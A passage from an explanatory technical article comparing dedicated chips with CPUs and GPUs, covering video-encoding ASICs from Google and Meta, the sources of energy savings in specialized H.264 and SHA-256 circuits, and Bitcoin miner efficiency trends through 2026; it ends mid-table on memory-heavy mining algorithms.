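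Each encoder core processes a frame in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels for H.264 or 64 by 64 for VP9. The first stage looks for similar patches in up to three other frames, tries different ways to divide the block, and estimates how many bits and how much error each option would produce. The second stage packs the chosen option into the output stream. It also decodes the block, because later frames must build on the same slightly imperfect picture that the viewer's device will have. The last stage smooths the edges between blocks and stores the finished frame for later use as a reference.

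Memory bandwidth was the tightest limit on the design. For each frame of 4K video it encodes, a core reads the new frame and three reference frames and writes one frame back. At 11.9 MiB per frame and 60 frames per second, that comes to about 3.5 GiB per second. Ten cores would use 35 of the 36 GiB per second that the chip's memory can deliver, leaving almost nothing for the decoders. Google's engineers added a circuit that compresses reference frames without loss, which roughly halves the traffic from reading them. They also gave each core a small on-chip store for the part of the picture it is searching, so that it fetches each reference pixel at most twice per frame. Both measures work because an encoder reads its reference frames in a predictable order and uses the same pixels many times.

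Even the fixed steps have adjustable settings. According to Kuusela and Smullen, the core has hundreds of registers that software can change, which control settings such as the size of the search area and the number of options to consider for each block. The rate control runs as an ordinary program on the host server, so engineers can update it without restarting machines. These software changes made the later quality improvements possible, but they could not add a new standard, because that would require the fixed circuits to perform different operations.

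### Meta's video processor

Meta reached a similar design on its own. Its first video chip, the Meta Scalable Video Processor (MSVP), encodes H.264 and VP9, and a small CPU inside the chip handles rate control and decisions about whole frames. The company plans to move most of its "stable and mature" video work to the chip and keep using software for jobs that need special treatment or much higher quality, according to Meta's *MSVP* (2023).

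*Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* (2023) compares Meta's chip with software at matched quality, which Google's throughput table did not do. Meta's engineers encoded 83 typical user videos, each at six resolutions and eight quality levels, on a server with an Intel Xeon CPU, first using the CPU alone and then with 12 MSVP cards attached. At similar quality, the server with the cards encoded H.264 video 7.8 times as fast as libx264 on its "medium" setting. The gain was again far larger for VP9, at 50 times the speed of libvpx on its second-slowest tested setting.

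Each card uses about 10 watts, so 12 add only about 120 watts to the server. Each card adds the equivalent of 0.65 of the CPU server on H.264 and 4.2 such servers on VP9. The study gives no figures for total cost of ownership and no measured comparison with a GPU.

The size of the chip's advantage depends heavily on the software it is compared with. In a third test in the same study, MSVP's VP9 encoder was only 3.8 times as fast as SVT-AV1, a software encoder for AV1, the standard that followed VP9. SVT-AV1 ran at one of its fast settings, and the comparison was made at equal quality. The CPU was no faster than in the other tests, but AV1 has better ways to compress a picture, so a quick search through its options can match the results of a longer search in VP9. For viewers whose devices can play AV1, better software on the same CPU therefore achieves much of what the VP9 chip does.

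### Why one model predicted an 8,695-fold gain

In *ASIC Clouds*, Magaki and colleagues modeled a video encoding server as well as a Bitcoin mining server. They calculated that its total cost of ownership per frame would be 8,695 times lower than a CPU's, a gain about 260 times the one Google measured on VP9. Their baseline was a desktop Intel Core i7-4790K, which encodes 1.8 frames per second in H.265, a standard of the same generation as VP9. The modeled server, with 40 ASICs on a 28 nm process, would encode 159,000 frames per second. They did not include a GPU in the comparison.

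The accounting explains little of the difference. As in the Bitcoin comparison, the lifetimes are unequal and the purchase price seems to be missing. Correcting both problems gives a ratio of about 6,700 per year of work.

The CPU baseline does not explain it either. Magaki and colleagues do not state the frame size, but they based the ASIC on a published 4K codec chip. If the frames were 4K, the four-core desktop CPU encoded about 15 Mpix/s, or just under 4 Mpix/s per core. Google's Skylake server, with roughly 50 cores, encoded VP9 at about 3 Mpix/s per core.

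At 4K, the modeled ASIC server would encode about 1.3 trillion pixels per second, 86 times as many as Google's server with 20 VCUs. The codec chip behind the model was designed for smartphones and, according to the title of the paper describing it, used half a nanojoule per pixel. Meta's chip, at its rated speeds for 4K video, uses about 20 to 80 nanojoules per input pixel, although this includes the energy for decoding, scaling and several smaller outputs. Most of that gap probably reflects compression quality. Phone encoders save power by searching less for ways to compress the video, and Kuusela and Smullen report that existing hardware encoders needed up to five times as many bits as YouTube's at equal quality. Magaki and colleagues compared frames per second and did not check whether the phone chip's files were as small as the CPU's.

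The modeled server's two network connections, at 10 gigabits per second each, would also be too slow to supply its chips with enough video. Ranganathan and colleagues calculate that a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can supply at most about 600 billion pixels per second at the bitrates YouTube recommends for uploads. By that measure, the server's connections could supply 120 billion pixels per second, less than a tenth of what its chips could encode at 4K.

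The prediction is also well above the 500-fold energy gap measured between a simple processor and an H.264 ASIC in an earlier experiment. It is best read as an estimate of how much a fast, low-quality encoder gains over a slow, thorough one. Google's and Meta's measurements are better evidence of what a data center can gain.

### What each new standard required of existing chips

Kuusela and Smullen compare how long software takes to encode a video at best quality in successive standards, with H.264 set to 1.

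| Standard | Year | Software encoding time | Encoders in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 | 2003 | 1 | NVENC from 2012, VCU, MSVP |
| VP9 | 2013 | 10 | VCU and MSVP, but not the T4 |
| AV1 | 2018 | 200 | Nvidia's Ada GPUs, AMD's MA35D card |
| AV2 | 2026 | not given | to follow the software encoders |

Each new standard makes files roughly 30% to 50% smaller, depending on the source and the method of comparison. Software also takes much longer to encode video in the new standard, which makes a new chip more valuable just as the old one becomes outdated.

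VP9 was five years old when AV1 appeared, and Google had been working on its VP9 chip, the VCU, for about three of those years. The VCU cannot encode AV1. In April 2021, the month Google published its VCU study, 9to5Google reported that a second chip focused on AV1 was already reaching data centers. But DatacenterDynamics quoted Jeff Calow, a lead software engineer on the project, as saying that Google was still working on it. According to Jon Peddie Research, Calow said the company had always intended to build several generations.

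Although Meta designed MSVP after AV1 was finished, the chip can decode AV1 but not encode it. Meta postponed AV1 encoding to the next generation because it wanted to speed up the bulk of its work as soon as possible. SemiAnalysis wrote that a second-generation chip let Meta use AV1 widely in Reels, its short-video format, but in Streaming Media's *How Meta Transcodes Video in the Cloud*, a Meta engineer describes MSVP as supporting only VP9 and H.264 "at this point".

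Even so, the older chips stay useful, because services must keep producing video in older standards. Many televisions and phones decode video in fixed circuits and can never play a newer standard. When someone uploads a video, Meta first makes H.264 versions, since almost every device can play them. Even the largest services adopt new standards slowly. YouTube began using AV1 in 2018, Netflix in 2020 and Amazon in 2024, according to Neowin's *AV2, successor to popular YouTube, Netflix, Amazon codec AV1, has a hard battle ahead* (2026).

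Meta also uses its chip, MSVP, to help produce video in AV1, a standard the chip cannot encode. For a popular video, Meta looks for the combinations of resolution and compression level that give the best picture at a given bitrate. This can take 35 trial encodings, for example seven resolutions at five compression levels. MSVP runs these trials quickly in VP9 or H.264, and software then encodes only the best combinations in AV1. The trials can use a different standard because they only need to rank the combinations correctly.

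The cycle is starting again with AV2. The Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia), the industry group behind AV1, published the final specification in 2026. AV2 needs about 30% fewer bits than AV1 for the same quality on objective measures. According to AOMedia's *AV2*, its core compression tools will not change in later versions, so chip designers can build them into circuits. AOMedia had already released a preview with all the tools to give hardware makers a head start. Andrey Norkin, who co-chairs the group's codec committee, writes that experts from the major decoder manufacturers reviewed the proposed tools during development. AOMedia still expects software encoders and decoders to arrive before hardware ones, and AV1 and AV2 to coexist for a long time.

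### GPUs and dedicated encoders since the VCU

GPU makers have continued to improve their fixed-function encoders, which rival dedicated video cards in rated throughput. *Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* lists the makers' ratings for several products in 2023. AMD's Alveo MA35D, a dedicated video card with eight encoding engines, is rated for 32 high-definition (1080p) streams at 60 frames per second, or about 4,000 Mpix/s. Nvidia's Ada generation of GPUs has three NVENC blocks with a combined rating of 107 high-definition AV1 streams at 30 frames per second, or about 6,700 Mpix/s. Intel's Flex GPUs are rated at about 4,500 Mpix/s for H.265.

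These ratings are for real-time encoding and do not account for picture quality, price or power, where Google found GPUs lacking. Nvidia's RTX 50 series of gaming GPUs, released in 2025, has a ninth-generation NVENC encoder that improves picture quality in H.265 and AV1, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC*. The RTX 5090 has three of these encoders and exports video in a third less time than the previous generation. Each improvement raises the baseline that a new video ASIC has to beat.

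Large video services have nevertheless continued to use dedicated chips. SemiAnalysis reports that the startup NETINT sells a video ASIC to ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, which do not have to pay the whole cost of designing one. Meta still had its MSVP chip in production in March 2026, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the company's engineering blog. Meta controls the chip through FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, with the same interface that FFmpeg provides for Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's encoders. This setup lets a service move work between its own chips and GPUs with few software changes.

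## Where do the gains come from?

When a processor adds two numbers, it uses far more energy to fetch the instruction and move the numbers than to add them. A dedicated chip avoids most of this extra work, which explains most of the gain in both video encoding and Bitcoin mining. Mining chips also run at about half the usual voltage, which cuts energy use by roughly another factor of four.

### Turning a processor into a video encoder

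In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) studied how much energy each kind of specialization saves. They added special circuits to a general-purpose chip design in steps until it encoded H.264 video almost as efficiently as an ASIC. The starting chip had four simple processors, each handling one stage of the encoding. To match the ASIC's speed, it would have needed 500 times as much area and energy per frame.

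The first two of the video encoder's four stages used more than 90% of the energy. They search an earlier frame for matching patches, first to the nearest whole pixel and then to a quarter of a pixel. The third stage makes predictions within the frame and compresses the prediction errors. The last stage, called CABAC, packs the results into the output stream.

The starting chip executed about 8.6 billion instructions per frame at about 140 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) each, or 1.2 joules per frame. The paper lists the ASIC at 4 millijoules per frame, scaled from an older manufacturing process. These numbers put the gap closer to 300 times than 500. The savings from each later step are measured against the starting design, so they don't depend on which ratio is right.

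Fetching and decoding instructions, which an ASIC doesn't do, took less than a third of the processor's energy, so these steps alone don't explain the gap. Most of the rest went to reading and writing data in the cache and registers, passing values through the processor, and driving its clock and control circuits. With only its arithmetic units left, the processor would have used a twentieth of the energy, which is still 25 times as much as the ASIC used.

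The arithmetic units also wasted energy. They used about 5 pJ per operation, according to Hameed and colleagues' conference slides, while the 8- to 16-bit operations that H.264 needs take less than 1 pJ. More processors would have finished each frame sooner without saving energy, because they would have executed the same instructions.

The researchers first added parallel units like those in GPUs and modern CPUs. One instruction could then apply the same operation to between 8 and 18 values, and a processor could start two or three instructions per clock tick. They also merged common sequences of operations into single instructions. The first three stages ran 10 to 30 times faster, and the whole encoder used about a tenth of the energy it had before. The ASIC was still 50 times as efficient as the improved processors, because about 90% of the processors' energy went to overhead.

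Ordinary registers could not supply wider versions of these units with enough data to close the gap, so the researchers designed storage and arithmetic together for each task. For example, to compare a block of 16 by 16 pixels with a candidate patch, the encoder adds up the differences between 256 pairs of pixels. The next candidate is usually one pixel away, so it shares 240 of its 256 pixels with the previous one. The researchers built a grid of 256 difference units and connected it to a store that can shift the whole patch by one pixel in a single clock cycle. One instruction then compares all 256 pairs, and the processor rarely has to load new pixels. This stage became 200 to 300 times as energy-efficient as it was on the starting chip.

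The quarter-pixel search estimates each value between pixels from six neighboring pixels, and each new estimate needs only one new pixel. The researchers used a short queue that drops the oldest pixel when a new one arrives, and they wired all six positions directly to the arithmetic circuits. With this design, the data-handling and arithmetic circuits for this step used less than a thirtieth of the energy of the ordinary approach.

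With custom units in every stage, the chip matched the ASIC's speed in a similar area. It used 160 times less energy than the starting design, which brought its energy use within a factor of three of the ASIC's. In an earlier version of the study, Hameed and colleagues (2010) reported that the general parallel units cut energy use sevenfold and the custom ones cut it a further 25-fold, for a similar total of 175-fold.

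The finished chip still ran programs, so programmability accounted for at most a factor of three in the original gap. Most of the gap came from using general-purpose storage and arithmetic for a narrow job. Closing it made the chip much less general, since each stage needed two or three custom units with little use in other work. Hameed and colleagues acknowledge that some would call this building an ASIC inside a processor.

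The 500-fold gap is far larger than the 6.7-fold gain in H.264 work per watt that Google measured for its own chip. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Google's CPUs had wide parallel units and ran software that skips much of the search. Hameed and colleagues report that parallel units cut energy use tenfold and that such shortcuts can make the search up to ten times faster, so the two together could shrink a gap of 500 to about 5. These advantages can't explain the whole difference, because the same paper lists a Pentium 4 that had both and still used 500 times the ASIC's energy. The ASIC in the experiment also used only about 4 nanojoules per pixel, compared with 20 to 80 for Meta's chip, so it probably searched less thoroughly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where a processor's energy goes than of how much a data center can save.

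### A formula for instruction overhead

Instruction overhead is the energy a processor spends on an instruction beyond the useful operations themselves. Let *o* be the overhead per instruction, *e* the energy of one basic operation, and *n* the number of operations per instruction. Then:

useful share of energy = *n·e* / (*o* + *n·e*)

For the H.264 processor, *o* is about 140 pJ. The basic operations take a few tenths of a picojoule, so the table uses 0.3 pJ as an illustration. The last column compares the total energy with the energy of the basic operations alone, which is roughly what an ideal ASIC would use.

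| Operations per instruction | Energy per operation | Useful share | Energy compared with bare operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140.3 pJ | 0.2% | 468× |
| 10 | 14.3 pJ | 2.1% | 48× |
| 256 | 0.85 pJ | 35% | 2.8× |
| 500 | 0.58 pJ | 52% | 1.9× |

The last column is close to the gaps Hameed and colleagues found: 500 at the start, 50 with general parallel units and just under 3 with custom units. Their widest instructions did 256 operations, and their slides show that arithmetic used over 35% of the energy at that stage. The match is partly luck, because the real overhead changed as the researchers altered the chip. At ten operations per instruction, the formula gives a useful share of only 2%. They reported about 10% because they counted all the energy the arithmetic units used, not just the energy for the bare operations.

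The last column is also the most a dedicated chip can gain by removing overhead. The limit is high when each operation uses little energy and the baseline does few operations per instruction. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives an extreme case. An ARM processor that reorders its instructions to run faster uses 250 pJ per instruction, of which a 16-bit addition needs only 0.032 pJ. Dally puts the overhead of GPUs lower, at 30 pJ per instruction. That is 20 times the energy of a plain 16-bit multiply-add, but only about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic in an instruction that uses the GPU's matrix units.

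### How a hash function becomes a circuit

In a mining circuit, *n* is in the thousands and the overhead is almost zero. Each of the 64 rounds of SHA-256 combines several 32-bit numbers and a constant using addition, simple logic on individual bits, and rotation, which shifts the bits and moves those that fall off one end to the other. A complete Bitcoin hash takes a few thousand operations, according to Taylor. A processor needs instructions for these operations and incurs the overhead on each one.

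Most mining chips have a separate circuit for every round, which engineers call an unrolled design. *ASIC Clouds* describes one with 128 stages. Registers between the rounds hold the intermediate results, so 128 attempts can be in progress at once.

Unrolling nearly eliminates some of the work. A given round always uses the same constant, so designers can build it into that round's circuit and the chip never has to fetch it. Rotations always move bits by the same distance, so they need no logic, only wires to each bit's new position. Each round's results go straight into the next, so the circuit needs registers but no larger memory.

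A rough calculation shows how much energy this saves. AMD's 7970 GPU used 419 joules per billion hashes, or about 140 pJ per operation if a double hash takes 3,000 operations. The ASIC server that Magaki and colleagues modeled would use 0.17 pJ per operation, which is about what the arithmetic alone should use. The GPU's figure equals the overhead of the H.264 processor only by coincidence, since the chips use different processes and the GPU's figure covers the entire card.

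Designers can also remove steps that Bitcoin doesn't need. Intel did this in BonanzaMine, a 7 nm mining chip described in WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC* (2022). The system computes the unchanging parts of the block header once, as mining software does on a GPU. The circuit can also stop before the final rounds once it has enough of the hash to check. Such shortcuts removed 8 of the 128 rounds and reduced the circuit's area by about 8%. Intel also replaced the registers between rounds with simpler storage circuits, which cut the power used for storage and clocking by up to half. The circuit that prepares the input for each round runs at half the clock speed, which made the chip another 10% more efficient.

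A large gain doesn't require unrolling. BitFury's 55 nm chip, which was more efficient than the first 28 nm miners, computed each hash by reusing a single round circuit. It gave up some of the free wiring, but like the unrolled chips, it had no instructions to fetch and its circuits did nothing but hash.

### Why mining chips run at low voltage

Chips use energy whenever their wires switch between 0 and 1, because the circuit has to charge them to the supply voltage. The energy is ½*CV*², where *C* is the capacitance (the charge a wire holds per volt) and *V* is the voltage. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the energy to a quarter, though it also slows the chip.

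Low voltage also keeps mining circuits from overheating. They run hot because the bits in a hash calculation are essentially random, so at least half the logic and all the registers switch every clock cycle. The table shows how the circuit Magaki and colleagues designed performs at different voltages.

| Supply voltage | Clock speed | Energy per billion hashes | Silicon per GH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
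| 1.0 V (standard) | 830 MHz | about 2.0 J | 0.8 mm² |
| 0.62 V (cheapest to buy) | 465 MHz | 0.79 J | 1.4 mm² |
| 0.49 V (lowest total cost) | 202 MHz | 0.51 J | 3.3 mm² |
| 0.40 V (least energy) | 70 MHz | 0.37 J | 9.4 mm² |

The energy in the first row is an estimate. It adds the server's power-conversion losses to the 1.6 joules that the circuit itself would use, which makes it comparable with the other rows.

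Lowering the voltage from 1.0 to 0.49 volts reduces the energy by a factor of 3.9, close to the 4.2 that the formula predicts. Lowering it further to 0.40 volts should save another third of the energy but saves only 28%, partly because transistors leak a little current even when not switching, and a slower chip leaks for longer during each hash. This further reduction also nearly triples the silicon needed, and the extra silicon costs more than the electricity saved.

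BonanzaMine, a real chip, runs at an even lower voltage. Its mining circuits use 0.355 volts, while the small part that handles communication and timing uses 0.75 volts. By the formula, running the mining circuits at 0.75 volts would take about 4.5 times as much energy per hash. Because its transistors are newer, the chip still reaches 1.35 to 1.6 GHz, several times the clock speed of the modeled 28 nm circuit. It uses about 0.055 joules per billion hashes.

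The saving from low voltage counts as part of the gain from specialization because a mining chip can benefit much more from low voltage than a GPU can. GPU makers can also lower the voltage, and Dally recommends about 0.5 volts for AI hardware. Even at 0.49 volts, four copies of the 28 nm mining circuit compute hashes faster than the entire 7970 GPU and take up less than 3 mm². The mining circuit also has no memory arrays, which GPUs depend on and which are hard to run at such low voltages. Low voltage accounts for a factor of about 4 in the modeled server's 820-fold energy advantage over the GPU, and the circuit design accounts for the remaining factor of about 210.

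### Which computations gain most

A dedicated chip gains most when the basic operations use few resources, the computation stores little data, the tasks are independent, and the program has few branches, which are points where an earlier result determines the next step.

Floating-point operations, which handle very large and very small numbers, take about ten times the energy of the small integer operations in H.264, according to Hameed and colleagues. They conclude that a processor doing ten floating-point operations at a time is already close to the best possible efficiency. This seems to overstate the processor's efficiency, because with *e* at 3 pJ and *o* still at 140 pJ, the formula gives a useful share of 18%, which leaves a possible gain of 5.7 times. That is still far below the 48 times possible for small integers.

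Memory access limits the gain because an ASIC has to use energy on it too. Dally puts the energy of reading one word of data at 5 pJ from a small memory next to the arithmetic, 50 pJ from a larger memory on the same chip, and 640 pJ from a separate memory chip. If every operation needed one word from a separate memory chip, the H.264 processor, at one operation per instruction, would use about 780 pJ per operation and an ASIC about 640 pJ, a gain of only 1.2 times. Some digital currencies use memory-heavy hash functions to limit the advantage of ASICs in this way. An ASIC can save much more energy only if it uses each piece of data many times after reading it, as *Application Optimized Computing* (Qadeer, 2013) found for programs limited by memory. Video encoders can do this, as Google's chip does with the pixels of its reference frames.

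Independent tasks keep the whole circuit busy. If each mining attempt needed the result of the previous one, a 128-stage pipeline could work on only one attempt at a time, leaving 127 stages idle. Low voltage would also be less attractive, because it slows the circuit, and adding more copies of the circuit could not make up for the longer wait for each result.

Branches limit how much work a designer can combine into one step. In CABAC, the last stage of the H.264 encoder, each step depends on the outcome of the one before. Qadeer found that designers could merge only 10 to 15 operations into one instruction in such programs, compared with hundreds in the block search. Custom units cut CABAC's energy by a factor of 8, while the other stages improved by factors of 60 to 350. CABAC used only 1.7% of the starting chip's energy, but even a stage this small can limit the whole chip's savings.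 If the researchers had left it unchanged and cut the energy of everything else to zero, the total would have fallen only 59-fold.

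## Did the gains continue after the first dedicated chips?

Mining chips kept improving after the first ASICs, but mostly because manufacturers made better transistors. Between late 2012 and 2016, the number of hashes a mining chip computed per square millimeter rose 510-fold, and better design contributed less than a factor of two. Energy use per hash has since fallen tenfold. Newer manufacturing processes probably explain a factor of four or five of that, which leaves about a factor of two for everything else. No later design change has come close to the several-hundredfold gain that miners got by replacing GPUs with ASICs.

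### Separating design from manufacturing

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), computer engineers at Princeton, studied how much of a specialized chip's progress comes from its designers. In *The Accelerator Wall*, they define the chip specialization return (CSR) as follows:

CSR = reported gain / gain expected from better transistors alone

For example, if a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone should have made it 10 times as fast, its CSR is 12/10, or 1.2. A CSR of 1 means the new chip's designers used their transistors as well as the old chip's designers did, and a lower value means they used them less well.

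To estimate the expected gain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model needs a chip's process node, area, clock speed and power limit. Makers of specialized chips often don't disclose how many transistors they use, so the model estimates the number from the area *A* in square millimeters and the node *N* in nanometers:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (*A*/*N*²)<sup>0.877</sup>

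By this formula, a 100 mm² chip has about 0.8 billion transistors at 28 nm and 2.2 billion at 16 nm. The exponent is below 1 because designers find it harder to fill a large, complex chip. The model then calculates how many transistors can be active within the power limit, and uses published equations for how speed and energy use change from node to node. The power limit matters most for large chips. An 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could in theory do 1,000 times as much work as a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but limited to 800 watts it could do only about 300 times as much.

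### What the model shows for Bitcoin

Mining machines contain very different numbers of chips, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared hashes per second per square millimeter of silicon. Over three and a half years, ASICs went from 130 nm to 16 nm and improved 510-fold on this measure. Better transistors alone should have produced a 307-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for better design. Design did not improve in the last two years of the data.

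Measured by energy, the return on design fell sharply between the early 130 nm and 110 nm chips and the later 28 nm and 16 nm chips, although it rose within each group. Manufacturers had moved from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, and their designs didn't improve as fast as their transistors.

When a chip computes one fixed function by brute force, designers have few ways to improve the chip. The only improvement to the algorithm that Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention is ASICBoost, which made mining about 20% more efficient but can be used only once. Miners normally try many nonces in an inner loop and change the rest of the block header in an outer loop. ASICBoost combines the two loops so that several attempts share some of the work of preparing their inputs.

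The factor of 1.7 is much less certain than the factor of 510. The transistor formula comes from CPUs and GPUs, which contain large memories, while mining circuits are almost entirely logic. The formula also uses the node name as if it were a real length. If transistors shrink less than the node names suggest, some of the gains attributed to manufacturing came from design.

The mining data came from datasheets, a Bitcoin wiki and online forums, and figures from such sources can differ widely. For example, published figures for the first Avalon miner's energy use differ by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size in the oldest chip's speed or area would change the design gain from 1.7 to either 1.1 or 2.6.

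Speed per area can also be a misleading measure for mining chips. Running a circuit at low voltage saves energy but takes more silicon for the same speed. Miners often want this tradeoff, even though it lowers the chip's speed per square millimeter.

The 15-month rush to 28 nm may also have lowered the results. Some of the first 28 nm chips were less efficient than BitFury's 55 nm one, so their designs could still have been improved. But these problems would have to be very large to change the main result. Even if design had contributed three times the model's estimate, transistors would still account for a factor of 100.

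### Video, graphics and neural networks

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the same method to three other kinds of chips.

| Chips | Process nodes | Gain in speed | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 130 to 16 nm | 510× | 1.7 |
| Video decoder ASICs | 180 to 28 nm | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games | 65 to 16 nm | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6 |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 28 and 20 nm | about 9× and 24× | up to 6 |

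The video decoders were 12 research chips presented between 2006 and 2017. The fastest decoded 64 times as many pixels per second as the oldest, but it had about 36 times as many transistors, and those transistors were faster. The comparison slightly understates the newer chip's improvement, because it decoded H.265, which is more complex than the H.264 standard the oldest chip decoded. The result may not apply to encoders, because engineers can keep improving their search methods.

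For graphics, the researchers used frame rates from 24 games, including *Grand Theft Auto V*. In the five tests they show in detail, which cover three games at different settings, frame rates rose four- to sixfold in six years, while CSR ended between 0.95 and 1.44. The first GPU design on a new node usually made poorer use of its transistors than the last design on the old one, and later designs on the new node caught up. Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal design had about the same CSR as its 65 nm Tesla design. Keeping CSR level still took engineering work, since using many more transistors equally well requires new designs and programming tools.

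Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied FPGA versions of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Within about four years, the best version of AlexNet became 24 times as fast and the best version of VGG-16 nine times as fast. Some of the gain came from better algorithms, such as a method that applies small image filters with fewer multiplications. VGG-16 improved less, probably because it needs three times as much data and about 20 times as many operations per image, which strains the FPGA's resources. But the fastest versions were faster because they used more of a larger chip, and their CSR was no higher than that of slower ones. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected CSR to level off as the field matured.

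Across the four cases, the largest design gains came when engineers moved a job to a new kind of chip, such as from FPGAs to ASICs. After that, progress mostly tracked improvements in manufacturing. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that jobs suit dedicated chips when they are simple, highly parallel and well understood, but that these properties also let designers quickly find a nearly optimal design. The neural-network result fits this explanation, but it covers only two networks over four years, which is thin evidence for how long a young field can keep improving.

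### How much improvement was left?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also estimated how good each kind of chip could become on the last process node, which they took to be 5 nm. They drew a line through the best existing chips and extended it in two ways. The optimistic projection assumes that a chip's performance keeps rising in proportion to what its transistors can do. The pessimistic projection assumes that each doubling of transistor capability adds only a fixed amount of performance.

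| Chips | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video decoder ASICs | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| GPUs running games | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

Some of these ranges are too wide to be useful, but the one for Bitcoin's energy efficiency can be checked against later mining machines. It implies that the best 5 nm miner would use between 12 and 41 joules per trillion hashes (J/TH; 1,000 J/TH is 1 J/GH). The researchers thought the pessimistic estimate, here 41 J/TH, generally fitted energy efficiency better. Bitmain beat that figure in 2019, the year the study appeared, with a 7 nm machine that used 39.5 J/TH. Its 5 nm Antminer S19 XP used 21.5 J/TH in 2022, about half the pessimistic estimate but well above the optimistic one.

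Miners have also since gone below 12 J/TH. This doesn't contradict the study's main argument, because chipmaking has moved beyond the 5 nm node.

### Mining machines from 2016 to 2026

*Bitcoin ASIC Release Timeline*, by the mining-equipment vendor D-Central, lists the makers' specifications for 41 machines. The table shows some of the most efficient, plus a newer one from Bitdeer, a Singapore-based miner that designs its own chips.

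| Machine | Year | Process | Energy (J/TH) | Gain over the S9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 16 nm | 98 | – |
| Whatsminer M10 | 2018 | 16 nm | 65 | 1.5× |
| Antminer S15 | 2018 | 7 nm | 57 | 1.7× |
| Antminer S17 Pro | 2019 | 7 nm | 39.5 | 2.5× |
| Antminer S19 XP | 2022 | 5 nm | 21.5 | 4.6× |
| Antminer S21 XP Hydro | 2024 | not listed | 12 | 8.2× |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | announced 2025 | not listed | 9.5 | 10.3× |
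| Bitdeer A4 Ultra Hydro | 2026 | not listed | 9.45 | 10.4× |

Bitcoin miners kept getting more efficient, but progress slowed greatly. Bitmain's first miner, the S1, used 2,000 joules per terahash (J/TH) in late 2013. That figure halved about every seven months from the S1 to the S9, then about every 32 months from the S9 to the S23. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) attributes the slowdown to maturing designs and the growing difficulty of shrinking transistors, but notes that progress has picked up again since 2023.

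By a rough calculation, manufacturing accounts for a factor of 4.5 in the tenfold gain since the S9, and design, voltage and cooling account for the remaining factor of 2.3. This assumes that the S23 uses a 3 nm process, which the most advanced mining chips had reached by 2024, according to the Cambridge report. TSMC advertises a power saving of up to a factor of 2.2 for 7 nm over 16 nm, and the calculation assumes that the moves to 5 nm and 3 nm each saved another 30%, a typical claim for one generation. If the S23 were instead a 5 nm chip, manufacturing and everything else would each account for a factor of about 3.2.

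Design improvements still made miners more efficient when the node stayed the same. Canaan, which makes the Avalon miners, reduced the energy use of its 16 nm machines from 150 J/TH in 2016 to 65 J/TH in 2019, according to D-Central. The figures in between are less certain, since D-Central lists a 2018 model at 94.9 J/TH, while Canaan's annual report gives 109 J/TH for that series.

The S9 also didn't make full use of the 16 nm node. MicroBT's M10 used a third less energy than the S9 on the same node and was almost as efficient as the S15, Bitmain's first 7 nm miner. Two quarters later, Bitmain's second 7 nm design used 31% less energy than its first. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had found the same pattern in GPUs, where the first design on a new node didn't make full use of it. Measured from the M10 instead of the S9, the S23's total gain is 6.8-fold, and only a factor of 1.5 remains after removing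 the estimated effect of manufacturing.

Some of the remaining gain came from better cooling. Transistors leak more current when hot, as Bitdeer's *Bitcoin Mining Efficiency* explains, so water cooling saves energy in the chip itself. The water-cooled S21 XP uses 12 J/TH, while the air-cooled version uses 13.5. Bitdeer's best air-cooled A4 machine uses 10.9 J/TH and is nine times as efficient as the S9, which is also air-cooled.

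A chip's efficiency also depends on its voltage, and makers may report it at a lower voltage than a complete machine uses. Bitdeer (2025) reported 9.7 J/TH for its SEAL03 chip in a low-voltage, power-saving mode. The company had earlier projected 11 to 12 J/TH for the whole machine, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Touts 9.7J/TH Efficiency in A3 Bitcoin Chip Tests* (2025).

Bitdeer hoped for a much larger gain through design. A normal circuit charges its wires and throws the charge away, but the company planned to reuse each charge four to six times. Fidelity's article reported in March 2025 that Bitdeer expected the A4 to use only 5 J/TH, even on a process a couple of generations old. The A4 that Bitdeer (2026) launched a year later uses 9.45 J/TH at best, about the same as Bitmain's S23. In its announcement, the company credits "advanced process nodes" and does not mention reusing charge.

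Slower progress has made mining machines last longer. Early machines earned most of their bitcoins within three months, but by 2025 a machine usually lasted three or four years before newer models made it obsolete, according to Fidelity's article. Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed 49 companies that ran nearly half of the network's computing power in June 2024. Their machines used 28.2 J/TH on average, only slightly less than Bitmain's best new machine had used four years earlier.

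## What happened when mining algorithms were changed or made memory-heavy?

Other cryptocurrencies also reward miners for computing hashes, so their miners have the same reason as Bitcoin miners to buy efficient chips. But they use different hash functions, and ASICs have a much smaller advantage over general-purpose chips on functions that depend on memory. In energy per hash, the advantage is 820-fold for Bitcoin, 155-fold for Litecoin, about twofold for Ethereum, and one- to fourfold for Monero's current function. Monero also changed its function several times in 2018 and 2019, and each change could make existing ASICs useless for mining it.

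| Coin and hash function | Memory needed | Dedicated hardware | Process | Compared with | Gain in energy per hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
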